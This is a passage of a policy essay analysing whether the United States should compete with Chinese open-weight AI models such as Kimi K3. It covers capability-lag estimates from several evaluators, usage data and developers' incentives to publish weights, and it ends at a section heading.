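# Should the United States race China on open-weight AI models?

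## What open weights are and how the question arose

An open-weight AI model is one whose weights, the numbers it learns in training that determine what it does, anyone can download, run and modify. Simon Hedlin (2026) notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that most of the capable open-weight models of 2026 are Chinese, including Moonshot AI's Kimi, Alibaba's Qwen and the DeepSeek models. The strongest American models are closed, meaning that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights private and sell access through their own services. In July 2026 Moonshot released a model that came close to the best American ones, and people in Washington and the AI industry have since argued about how the United States should respond. One answer is that American developers should publish more open-weight models, and more capable ones.

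### How a model is made, run and changed

A large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and its rivals, starts as a huge set of numbers, called weights, that do nothing useful. In training, the developer feeds the model text and other data while an algorithm adjusts the weights until the model predicts that data well. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* compares the weights to billions or trillions of dials. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips weeks or months and produces a file containing the finished weights.

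Running the model means using the finished weights, without changing them, to compute a reply to a prompt one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Anyone with the file and enough hardware can do this without the developer's permission or knowledge, and a company can run a copy on its own server without sending its prompts to the developer.

"Enough hardware" can mean a lot of hardware, though. Kimi K3, the model at the centre of the present dispute, has 2.8 trillion weights (also called parameters), which fill 1.56 terabytes according to the software developer Simon Willison's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026). Moonshot's launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), recommends running the model on 64 or more accelerators, the chips that do AI computation. K3 has a "mixture of experts" design, in which each token passes through only part of the network. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card lists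 896 experts. The model selects 16 of them for each token, so about 104 billion weights are active at a time. This saves computation but not memory, because the next token may need different experts and the operator has to keep all of them loaded. In practice, only companies and institutions with large clusters run K3 themselves, and everyone else rents it from a host. Willison counted seven hosts on OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to different models, on the day the weights appeared. Other open-weight models are small enough to run on a personal device.

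Fine-tuning is further training that adapts a finished model to a task or changes its behaviour. It starts from weights that somebody else paid to produce and takes a small fraction of the computing used to train the original model. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that Anysphere, the American company behind the Cursor coding tool, fine-tuned Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2.5 to make its own proprietary coding model. A user can also fine-tune a model to stop refusing harmful requests, and the developer cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. The law professor Chinmayi Sharma, quoted in GZERO Media's *Open vs. closed* (2026), points out that someone can keep using an old version after the developer has found a serious flaw in it.

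Distillation is training one model on the outputs of another. It requires only those outputs, not the weights, so a company can distil a closed model through that model's ordinary paid service.

Open-weight developers usually keep their training data and code to themselves. Developers of fully open models, such as the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, release the data, code and recipe along with the weights. Outsiders who have only the weights can test and alter a model but cannot trace what went into it. For that reason, James Landay, a computer scientist at Stanford, told Scientific American that organisations should be cautious about adopting models released this way.

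People often call all of this "open source", but the licences differ in what they let users do. Moonshot's licence for K3 requires any business that hosts models for others to sign a separate agreement before using K3 commercially if the business and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over twelve months. The licence for Kimi K2, a year earlier, required only that very large products display the model's name. Willison credits Moonshot for using the term "open weight" in its materials, but its product page describes K3 as open source.

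### From Llama to Kimi K3

American organisations led the early period of open AI. In a July 2025 essay for VentureBeat, Clément Delangue dated that lead to 2016–2020, when Google, OpenAI and Stanford published both models and methods. Delangue runs Hugging Face, the main site for posting and downloading models, and his company depends on open releases, but the outline is not controversial. The leading American developers then kept the weights of their flagship models private, including those of GPT-4, Claude and Gemini. Meta instead released the weights of Llama in 2023, which did much to popularise open-weight language models and put the United States ahead in them. Developers posted tens of thousands of Llama variants on Hugging Face.

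DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025 under a licence that allowed broad reuse. The model has 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active at a time. Within days it was the most-liked model in Hugging Face's history, and within a week the American stock market fell. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) compares R1's reception with K3's. Delangue wrote that American AI was being built on Chinese foundations for the first time. Whether it was the first time is hard to check, but American developers did adopt R1 quickly. On 11 July 2025 Moonshot released Kimi K2, which has one trillion parameters. Willison (2025), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K2-Instruct*, guessed that it was the largest open-weight release up to then.

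Twelve days later the Trump administration made open models a matter of national policy. The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) called for "leading open models founded on American values". Its reasons were mostly practical. Startups can build on open models without depending on one supplier, businesses and agencies can keep sensitive data in-house, and academics often need a model's weights and training data to run rigorous experiments. The plan also gave a strategic reason, that open models could become global standards in some areas of business and research.

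The measures it recommended are modest by comparison:

- develop a market for computing power with spot and forward contracts, as for commodities, so that startups and academics need not sign long leases with the big cloud companies;
- widen researchers' access to private computing, models and data through the National AI Research Resource, a federal pilot programme, and prepare it for permanent operation;
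- publish a new federal research plan;
- have the Commerce Department bring together interested parties to encourage small and medium-sized businesses to adopt open models.

None of these pays anyone to train a leading open model, and the White House let developers decide whether to release weights. It also did not explain what "leading" meant, which could be either the best model that anyone can download or the one that most people choose.

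OpenAI published its gpt-oss open-weight models in August 2025. Google also has a family of open models, but both companies offer their most capable systems only through services they control. The American startup Thinking Machines released its first open-weight model, Inkling, on 15 July 2026.

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 the next day. (Beijing's city government gives this date in *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026); Scientific American gives 17 July.) K3 handles images as well as text and can take in a million tokens at once. Unlike R1, it was not cheap. Moonshot charges $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, and most of the hosts Willison found charged the same. Even so, demand exceeded Moonshot's computing capacity within three days, and the company stopped taking new subscriptions. Moonshot released the weights on 27 July.

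Moonshot itself said K3 trailed the best closed models of the time, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Outside rankings were roughly consistent with this. Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* reports that K3 ranked fourth on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of many tests, and first on WebDev Arena, which ranks models on building websites.

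The political dispute started before anyone could download the model. On 21 July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions, and the next day Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office, accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Fable, according to *White House accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing US technology* (Hamit, 2026). Moonshot denied it. On 24 July more than twenty companies, including Nvidia and Microsoft, published a letter against restricting open weights. Google and OpenAI signed over the weekend, but Anthropic did not, according to *Anthropic's lonely island* (Axios, 2026).

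Few rules have come of this. By November American officials had taken no punitive action against Chinese AI companies, though they were discussing whether to make American firms disclose their use of Chinese models, according to a Reuters story in the Hindustan Times, *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. The same month congressional investigators urged the country to build its own open-weight ecosystem. Beijing had also begun to reconsider its own policy. In October China's Ministry of Commerce proposed export controls on AI tools capable of attacking critical infrastructure, with possible limits on deploying "world-leading" language models overseas. Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, also report that Alibaba released its newest flagship Qwen model without weights.

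### Three questions that the debate runs together

People who argue about Chinese open weights tend to answer one question and draw conclusions about another. There are at least three:

1. Should the United States restrict Chinese models, for example by a ban, a trade blacklist or a disclosure rule?
2. Should the United States supply open-weight models of its own?
3. How capable should those models be, compared with the best model that anyone can already download?

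Answering the third question requires four terms. The open frontier is the capability of the best downloadable model from any country at a given time, and the closed frontier is the capability of the best closed models. An open-weight release is a matching release if it is no more capable than the best model already downloadable, and an exceeding release if it raises the open frontier. When K3's weights came out, an American open-weight model as good as K3 would have been a matching release, and publishing the weights of Fable 5 would have been an exceeding one.

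Answering the first question settles very little about the other two. Opposing restrictions, as the companies that signed the July letter did, does not commit a company to publishing a model. Bessent threatened sanctions while professing support for open-source AI. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in a post on the company's website that it had never advocated a ban and called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good", according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). He also asked for safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. He has a commercial interest, and he conceded that a ban would shield companies like his from competition. Still, his position is coherent, since he can oppose a ban and favor open models in general while making his support conditional on how capable they are.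 His condition differs from a matching rule because it depends on what tests find and would apply even to a model no better than K3.

The second and third questions are most often confused. Delangue argued at the end of his essay that to lead in AI the United States must lead in open-source AI, which makes having good American open models and having the world's best one sound like the same goal. Most of the reasons in the Action Plan support only having good American open models. A hospital that cannot send patient records to an outside service needs weights it can run itself, and an American model equal to K3 would serve it as well as K3 does. A researcher who wants to examine training data needs a fully open model, but not necessarily the best one. A hosting company that dislikes Moonshot's licence needs an equivalent model with better terms.

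So a person can consistently answer yes to the second question and still oppose an exceeding release. A matching release gives American users a domestic option, and someone who wants to misuse a capable model, or a rival developer who wants to study one, could already download something as good. An exceeding release gives users more, but it also gives everyone a capability that was previously available only through a service whose operator can refuse requests and close accounts. The extra benefit then has to justify the extra risk, and the case for having American open models doesn't show that it does.

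One reasonable objection is that an American model that only equals Chinese ones may not win users over. Uren reports that Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere told congressional investigators they choose models on performance, cost, latency and flexibility. An American model that ties on performance therefore has to be better in some other way. People who want American models to displace Chinese ones, and not just to be available, have some reason to want a release that outperforms the Chinese models. The two camps seem to disagree mainly about whether price, licence terms and country of origin are enough to move users when performance is equal.

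Another objection is that no single number measures overall capability. In Moonshot's own results, K3 scored higher than Fable 5 on SWE-Marathon, a test of long programming jobs (42.0 to 35.0), but lower on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, without tools (43.5 to 53.3). Moonshot notes that Fable 5 hit fallbacks on 35% of the SWE-Marathon tasks, which may have lowered its score. An American model with K3's average could be well ahead of it in one field, such as finding software vulnerabilities, so a developer that wants only to match K3 would have to compare the two field by field. Size also matters, because a model with K3's abilities that ran on one office machine would count as a matching release under the definition, yet it would give those abilities to many people who cannot assemble 64 accelerators.

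The open frontier also advances over time, and so far Chinese developers have done the most to advance it. If Beijing adopts its draft controls and Chinese companies hold back their best weights, the level a release must reach to match the frontier will stop rising. An American developer that kept improving its open models would then be exceeding the frontier without a new Chinese release to match.

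## How far apart the two countries are

The gap between American and Chinese AI can mean either of two distances. Let F be the capability of the best closed model at a given time, C that of the best Chinese open-weight model, and U that of the best American open-weight model. American companies have made the best closed models in 2026, and F has been the highest of the three and U the lowest. C is therefore the open frontier for now, and the open lag is the time between F reaching a level and C reaching it.

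Arguments about speed depend on F minus C. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes David Sacks, formerly Donald Trump's AI czar, as saying that the United States was "only six to nine months ahead of China" and that every month therefore counted. Amodei has argued in an essay on slowing AI development that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead, because Chinese projects would otherwise pull ahead. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and getting no clear answer. F minus C also matters to people who defend computer networks. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes it as time for defenders to prepare using the best closed models before attackers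 can download something as good.

The case for an American alternative depends on C minus U. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models are widely used across the American economy, and that the United States has no open-weight competitor at the price and performance customers want. Both findings could hold even if Chinese developers fell two years behind F, so long as U stayed below C. If an American company released an open-weight model equal to Kimi K3, C minus U would fall to zero and F minus C would not change. A small F minus C is therefore not in itself a reason to publish American weights.

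### The lag in general capability

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). To estimate the open lag for each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the open-weight model with the highest score so far and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The lag averaged four months. In October 2025, Epoch AI had estimated an average lag of three months since January 2023.

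"Not significantly better" is a lenient test. Epoch repeatedly resampled its benchmark data, recalculated the scores each time, and counted the open model as having caught up if it beat the older closed model in at least 5% of the samples. If Epoch had required the open model to have the higher score, the lag would have been six months.

The choice of test matters when converting months into index points. Epoch estimates that the best score has risen by about 15 points a year since 2024, so a four-month lag should equal 5 points (15 × 4/12). But Epoch also measured the difference directly and got 8 points (90% confidence interval 7 to 11). At 15 points a year, 8 points is about 6.4 months, close to the result of the stricter test. Most of the mismatch therefore seems to come from the 5% rule, and converting from "four months" underestimates the difference in capability by more than a third.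 The conversion also assumes steady progress, which is only roughly right. Epoch likens 8 points to the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, gets a longer lag. In April 2026 CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and placed it about eight months behind the frontier, level with GPT-5. Its method comes from educational testing and treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ, each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the model's chance of solving the task is

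p = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI fits all the abilities and difficulties together, giving equal weight to cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It then compares a Chinese model's ability with those of earlier American models.

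CAISI reports abilities on a scale where each 400-point increase multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds on a given task are about 14 times as good. The gap varies widely by subject. DeepSeek scored 97% and GPT-5.5 scored 100% on one set of competition mathematics problems, but they scored 44% and 78% on PortBench, CAISI's private test of rewriting command-line programs in another language.

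DeepSeek's own results put the same model level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old at the time. The choice of benchmarks seems to explain most of the difference between that two-month gap and CAISI's eight months. CAISI committed to its list of benchmarks before it had results, and the list includes tests that are not public. Developers can tune a model to public benchmarks, deliberately or not, and Epoch suspects that open-weight developers do more of this. In *How far behind are open models*, a comparison posted on the forum LessWrong, the gap between open and closed models is almost twice as large on private benchmarks as on public ones. The comparison may overstate the gap on private benchmarks, because people who run private tests on Chinese models often use outside hosts, and a badly configured host can make a model look worse than it is. Hosting problems can't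 explain CAISI's result, because CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights on servers it controlled and first reproduced the company's published score on a science test.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) suggests a shorter lag. Z.ai, a Beijing company, released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. CAISI judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at that point, with overall capability similar to GPT-5.2 from December 2025. The release dates imply a lag of about six months. Z.ai had ranked the model between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 for coding, but CAISI found it significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

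Other methods give similar figures. METR, a research non-profit, measures the length of task that a model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a person. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and advocates open models, fitted trends to METR's data and got a lag of 4.4 months, according to *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* in Tom's Hardware. Mozilla also estimated that open models were doubling their task length every 3.9 months and closed models every 5.5 months. If both rates held, open models would soon overtake closed ones, which is a good reason to doubt that the rates will hold. The lag is about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly, listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

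### The lag in cyber capability

UK AISI measured hacking skill with narrow tasks and cyber ranges. Each narrow task calls for a particular skill, such as reverse engineering a program or exploiting a website. UK AISI used 70 of these tasks, from novice to expert level, and gave each model five attempts per task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both from February 2026, which is a lag of four months. The cyber ranges are simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish on its own. One of them, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far on it as Opus 4.5, which was released a little under seven months earlier. UK AISI gives the ranges less weight because it has fewer of them, and they have no active defenders.

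The overall estimate, published in July 2026, was therefore a lag of four to seven months. In the institute's internal tests, open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had trailed by six to ten months. CAISI also found GLM-5.2's cyber skills similar to those of Opus 4.6, so the two governments' evaluators agree on at least that comparison.

UK AISI warned against extrapolating from this. In April 2026, two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had produced some of the largest jumps in cyber capability it had ever seen, and GLM-5.2 had caught up only with models from before those jumps. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gave an early indication of what catching up with the newer models would take. K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models,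 and it completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. The two institutes also asked K3 to build working attacks from 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choosing, while the best models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. K3 was therefore noticeably more capable than GLM-5.2 but still well below the best American models. The institutes did not estimate the remaining gap in months.

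In October, Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, put the best open-weight model on Epoch's cyber index, Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind. The estimates so far compare as follows:

| Evaluator | Open-weight models | What the tests cover | Months behind F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | best at each date, January 2023 to October 2025 | general capability | 3 |
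| Epoch AI | best at each date, January to May 2026 | general capability | 4, or 6 on the stricter test |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | general capability, with private tests | 8 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | general capability, with private tests | about 6, from release dates |
| UK AISI | models released January to September 2025 | cyber | 6 to 10 |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | cyber | 4 to 7 |
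| Barry | GLM-5.3 | cyber | 6 to 7 |

A reasonable reading of the 2026 rows is a gap of six months, give or take two. The popular figure of four months is at the low end and depends on a lenient test and largely public benchmarks. Even the higher figures may be too low, because American companies do not always release their most capable models and evaluators usually cannot test unreleased ones. However, UK AISI may have overstated the gap, because it made no special effort to get the best out of the open models and thinks it slightly underestimated them.

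It is much less clear whether the lag is growing or shrinking. Epoch's second estimate of the general lag was a month longer than its first, while UK AISI's estimate of the cyber lag fell. Barry's October figure is longer than the lag UK AISI found on its narrow tasks in July, but it comes from different tests, so it can't show that Chinese models have fallen further behind since then.

### What the Artificial Analysis scores add

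Press reports often use the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, on which K3 did well in July. In mid-June the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60 on it and GLM-5.2 scored 51. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) measures the lag in months by finding the first closed model to reach 51, GPT-5.4, which came out 3.4 months before GLM-5.2. By 1 September, according to Mozilla, the best open-weight model was only three points behind the leader.

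The newest scores look very different. Claude Fable 5.2 has 65 points and the leading Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, has 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Since no Chinese model scores higher, C is at most 47, and F minus C is at least 18 points on this index.

The apparent sixfold growth in the gap over a couple of months is unreliable because Artificial Analysis changed the tests that make up its index during that time. Some of the new tests, including one that tracks how often a model makes things up, hurt Chinese models. American companies also released several new models. K3 ranked third in July according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026), or fourth according to Yicai Global, and had fallen to ninth by the middle of September, although the model itself had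 not changed. Comparing two models on the same version of the index is useful, but a trend across versions means very little. Tom's Hardware suggests that the lag could reach nine months, but this projection assumes that tighter chip controls and better defences against distillation will slow Chinese developers down.

These scores are also for models running on large clusters. In Mozilla's data, the best open-weight model that fits on a single server scored 10 points below the best one overall, and the best that fits on a single graphics chip scored 23 points below. An organisation that runs models only on its own hardware and can't afford a cluster may therefore be much further behind F than the headline figures suggest.

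### How far American open models trail Chinese ones

None of the lag estimates above measures C minus U. Some of the best evidence on it comes from *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), which tracks about 1,500 open language models. The report grew out of data that Lambert first collected to argue for more American open models. On Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, China's DeepSeek V3 passed the best American open model in December 2024, and Chinese open models still led in January 2026. Lambert and Brand found the same order on the Artificial Analysis index, and they describe China's lead in performance as smaller than its lead in use.

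Epoch's scores allow a rough estimate of the gap. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the most downloaded open model in its size class, has an ECI score of 140.8. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, has 151.6. The difference is nearly 11 points, or between eight and nine months at 15 points a year. This probably overestimates C minus U, because gpt-oss was already eight months old by then and newer American models may well be better. Epoch lists Google's Gemma 4, also released in April, without a score.

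Eleven days before OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, Alibaba released a Qwen model that scored 145.8, so about half of the 11-point gap existed from the start. The other half built up as Chinese developers kept releasing models and OpenAI did not replace its own. OpenAI could build a much stronger model, since it launched the closed GPT-5, which scored 150, two days after gpt-oss. F minus C depends at least partly on what Chinese companies can build, while C minus U depends mostly on what American companies choose to publish, and they could close that gap quickly if they wanted to.

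### Whose models people use

Between February 2025 and February 2026, Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face and American models for 36.5%. Lambert and Brand find a much bigger Chinese lead. By their count, Chinese models passed American ones in cumulative downloads in late July 2025, and by March 2026 they had 1.15 billion against 723 million. Their figures imply that Chinese models received about 62% of new downloads in the year to March 2026 and American models 32%. The figures probably differ because Lambert and Brand count only the main generative language models and leave out many others, such as image generators. They also give their total as "over 3 billion" in one place and 2.04 billion in another, and their regional figures add up to the lower number.

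A download in this data is any request for a model's files. Automated software tests can fetch the same small model thousands of times, while a hosting company can download a large one once and serve it to a million people. Lambert and Brand removed suspicious spikes from their data up to July 2025 but used unfiltered counts from August on. The Chinese lead grew from 23 million to 428 million downloads in the unfiltered period, so its size is somewhat uncertain.

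The number of derivative models is harder to inflate by accident, because somebody has to modify a model and upload the result. Lambert and Brand count derivatives that have more than five downloads and whose uploaders name the original model. Chinese models were the basis for 10% of new derivatives in November 2023 and 70% in February 2026. The count excludes models that companies fine-tune privately, as Anysphere did with Kimi K2.5.

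A third source is traffic on OpenRouter, where developers pay for each token. Among the ten most used open models each month, the Chinese share of tokens rose from 2.8% to 72.7% in the 14 months to January 2026. This measures actual use, but only by people who chose a service built for switching between models, and shares there change quickly. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash went from nothing to 27% of these tokens within about a month of its release, and Meta's share fell from 37% to zero in seven months. A company that buys directly from OpenAI or runs a model on its own servers isn't in the data. Tom's Hardware reports that in August 2026, seven of the ten most used models of any kind on OpenRouter were Chinese-built open-weight models. Yet closed providers took 96% of the revenue from models there between May and September 2025. The periods differ, but the figures suggest that Chinese models can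 lead in volume while earning a small share of the revenue.

Each of these measures is weak alone, but they have different weaknesses and all point the same way, so it is fairly safe to say that Chinese models lead in open-weight use. It is less clear how much American businesses rely on them. The House Homeland Security Committee concluded that much of that use is hard to track.

The download lead also has less to do with the capability race than it first appears. Alibaba's Qwen family accounts for about 82% of the Chinese downloads that Lambert and Brand counted. Across all countries, about three quarters of downloads are of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, whereas Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. In May 2026 an American model was the most downloaded in four of Lambert and Brand's seven size classes, including the two that cover 7 to 50 billion parameters. Two of the four were Llama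 models from 2024, which had a long time to accumulate downloads, but the other two were OpenAI's gpt-oss models.

Lambert and Brand compare models of different ages and sizes by dividing each model's downloads at a given age by those of the tenth most downloaded model in its size class at the same age. On this measure gpt-oss-120b scored about 20 after six months, while DeepSeek V3.2, a much larger and more capable model, stayed below 1 in its own class. So American developers have already won users with a model well below C, in a size range where they had little competition. An American model as large and capable as K3 would compete for the heaviest users on services like OpenRouter, but most of the downloads that make up China's lead are of models small enough to run on a laptop.

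## Why trailing developers release their weights and leaders keep them

OpenAI could publish a much better open-weight model than gpt-oss and chooses not to, while Moonshot published the best model it had. Much of the difference comes from their positions in the market. OpenAI has customers who pay for models they can't get elsewhere, and it would lose many of them if other companies could run the same weights. Moonshot had fewer chips and a weaker model than OpenAI, so it had less to lose by giving its weights away. If this explanation is right, developers are likely to publish less as they catch up, and Chinese developers could release fewer open models whatever the United States does.

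### What a developer gains and loses

Publishing weights lets a developer reach more users than its own chips can serve. Moonshot could not meet the demand for K3 by itself, but once it released the weights, other hosts could serve customers too. Outside developers also adapt the model and find its faults, and the original developer can use what they learn in its next version. Customers who distrust a little-known foreign company can run the model themselves. ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, says openness has won Chinese developers trust, worldwide adoption and brand recognition, but has cost them revenue.

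Most of the lost revenue goes to users as lower prices. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* describes how cloud companies that host the same free weights compete and push the price towards the cost of computing. Moonshot limited this loss by giving K3 a stricter licence for large hosts than K2's. It still published the weights, but it had already become somewhat less open as it approached the level of the best closed models.

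A free model also limits what closed rivals can charge for any task it does about as well, which leaves them less money to train their next model. This is probably a weaker motive than it sounds, because every trailing developer benefits when the leader has to cut prices, and each would prefer that another company pay for the free model. The motive is stronger for a company like Meta, which earns its money from advertising and gives up little by making models cheap.

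A leading developer loses more by releasing its weights. Its customers pay a premium because no other model is equivalent, and that premium disappears if they can rent the same model from many hosts. Releasing the weights also shows competitors the model's architecture and gives them a copy whose outputs they can use to train their own models (distillation), with no risk that the developer will close their accounts. According to the Manhattan Institute, the leading American developers withhold the weights of even their older models partly because they fear distillation.

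A small example shows how these gains and losses trade off. Let R be what a developer would earn from a model by keeping it closed, k the share of R that it would still earn after publishing the weights, B the value of the extra users, improvements and trust, and L the loss from helping competitors. Publishing is the better choice when

kR + B − L > R, or equivalently B − L > (1 − k)R.

The figures below are invented for illustration. They are in millions of dollars a year and assume that k is 25% and B is 40.

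| Developer's position | Closed (R) | Sales kept if open (kR) | Other gains (B) | Help to competitors (L) | Open (kR + B − L) | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 months behind | 20 | 5 | 40 | 0 | 45 | open |
| 5 months behind | 40 | 10 | 40 | 5 | 45 | open |
| 1 month behind | 100 | 25 | 40 | 15 | 50 | closed |
| ahead | 200 | 50 | 40 | 40 | 50 | closed |

In this example, the return from releasing weights hardly changes as the developer improves, while the return from keeping them closed grows tenfold. The developer therefore gains little from catching up unless it stops releasing its weights.

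A shortage of chips can reverse the result. If the developer one month behind has only enough computing power to serve $40 million worth of customers, it would earn $40 million by staying closed and $50 million by publishing its weights. American chip controls therefore give Chinese developers a reason to keep publishing, while also making it harder for them to build good models.

Companies weigh this choice for each model separately, so one company can release some weights and keep others. OpenAI and Google release the weights of models that are too weak to take many customers from their flagships, so they lose little revenue and still gain users.

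### Sellers of chips and cloud services

Nvidia is in a different position because it sells what people need to run a model. If the model is free, customers have more to spend on running it, and a model as large as K3 needs a great deal of hardware. Shivam (2026) notes in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that wider use of open models can raise demand for Nvidia's chips, systems and software. Nvidia also helps to produce open models. In March 2026 it announced the Nemotron Coalition, in which Mistral AI, Thinking Machines and other developers pool research, data and computing to build them.

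A customer who runs an open-weight model on Microsoft's cloud pays Microsoft for the computing, and Microsoft pays the model's developer nothing unless the licence requires it. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a July letter against restricting open weights posted on the company's website, instead stresses the history of open-source software, which cut costs and gave American engineers a shared foundation to build on. That comparison may be sound, but Microsoft would have reason to make it even if it weren't. Microsoft's interests are also mixed, because it is a major investor in OpenAI.

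Both companies can profit from Chinese weights almost as easily as from American ones, and from a release that exceeds rival models as easily as from one that only matches them. Their support for open weights is therefore weak evidence about which releases would be good for the United States.

### What Beijing wants from open models

China's government has its own reasons to like open weights. Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* argues that openness has worked for Beijing under American chip controls because it stimulates innovation at home and lets Chinese models spread abroad without an export licence. The article adds that foreign dependence on these models gives China leverage. China can't recall downloaded weights, so any such leverage has to come from controlling future versions.

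Beijing has started to build institutions that could exercise this control. On 16 July 2026, the day Moonshot announced K3, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai. Homeland Security Newswire observes that an organisation able to spread Chinese models can also ration them. The Commerce Ministry has since hinted at how this might work. It told reporters it would provide additional help with technology exports for cooperation among WAICO members (IT之家, *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术*, 2026).

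Other signals that month conflicted. On 7 July an official at the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning ministry, said it wanted open and closed models to prosper together and would speed up AI legislation, according to etnet's *發改委：目前重點行業AI滲透率破80%* (2026). The next day Reuters reported that the Commerce Ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting overseas access to their most advanced models. The options went as far as barring public release, according to The Wire China (2026). On 17 July President Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries should encourage open source.

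Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, reads Xi's support for openness as conditional, while Homeland Security Newswire calls it unconditional. In his speech, Xi endorsed openness in international AI development, then immediately called for risk awareness and for keeping AI secure and controllable. Webster connects this to an old principle in Chinese law and policy of giving development and security equal weight, even where they conflict. In August, he thought Beijing had not yet decided how to balance them. Three months after the speech, the Commerce Ministry proposed export controls with special treatment for open-source releases, which fits Webster's reading better.

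Kendra Schaefer, who follows Chinese technology policy at the consultancy Trivium, thinks a major security incident could turn Beijing against open releases. In the Trivium China Podcast episode *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, she cites China's handling of COVID-19 as a reason to expect Beijing to shut off access rather than share what had happened.

### Meta and Alibaba change course

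Meta looks at first like a good example of a developer that stops releasing its weights as it catches up. When NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, studied open models under the Biden administration, it listed Meta among the developers releasing weights. In April 2026 Meta replaced Llama 4 with Muse Spark, whose weights it kept private.

But Meta had also been losing its OpenRouter users to Chinese models. In the example above, B is worth 40 only if people want the model. If a better free model reduced B to 10, a developer nine months behind would get 15 from publishing and 20 from staying closed. The better free model might also take the developer's paying customers, though Meta can put a closed model into its own apps. So Meta may have stopped publishing its weights because it no longer gained enough from doing so, rather than because it had caught up. In August it returned to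 open weights on a smaller scale with a model called Muse Glimmer.

Alibaba fits the prediction better. It built the most downloaded family of Chinese open models, then released its newest flagship Qwen model without weights. It also sells cloud computing, so it can serve many customers itself. Free weights bring business to its competitors' clouds as well as its own, whereas a closed flagship can bring customers to Alibaba alone. But Alibaba was also one of the companies the Commerce Ministry called in before July, so it may have withheld the weights to stay on good terms with regulators, and the timing is consistent with either explanation.

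Moonshot is the clearest counterexample, because it published K3 even though the model came close to the best American ones. The shortage of chips may explain this, and so may K3's licence, which lets Moonshot keep more of the revenue. The record supports the general idea that incentives to publish weaken near the frontier. But it covers only a handful of companies, each with several plausible motives, so we cannot infer from it how close a company has to get before it stops publishing.

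### The draft export controls

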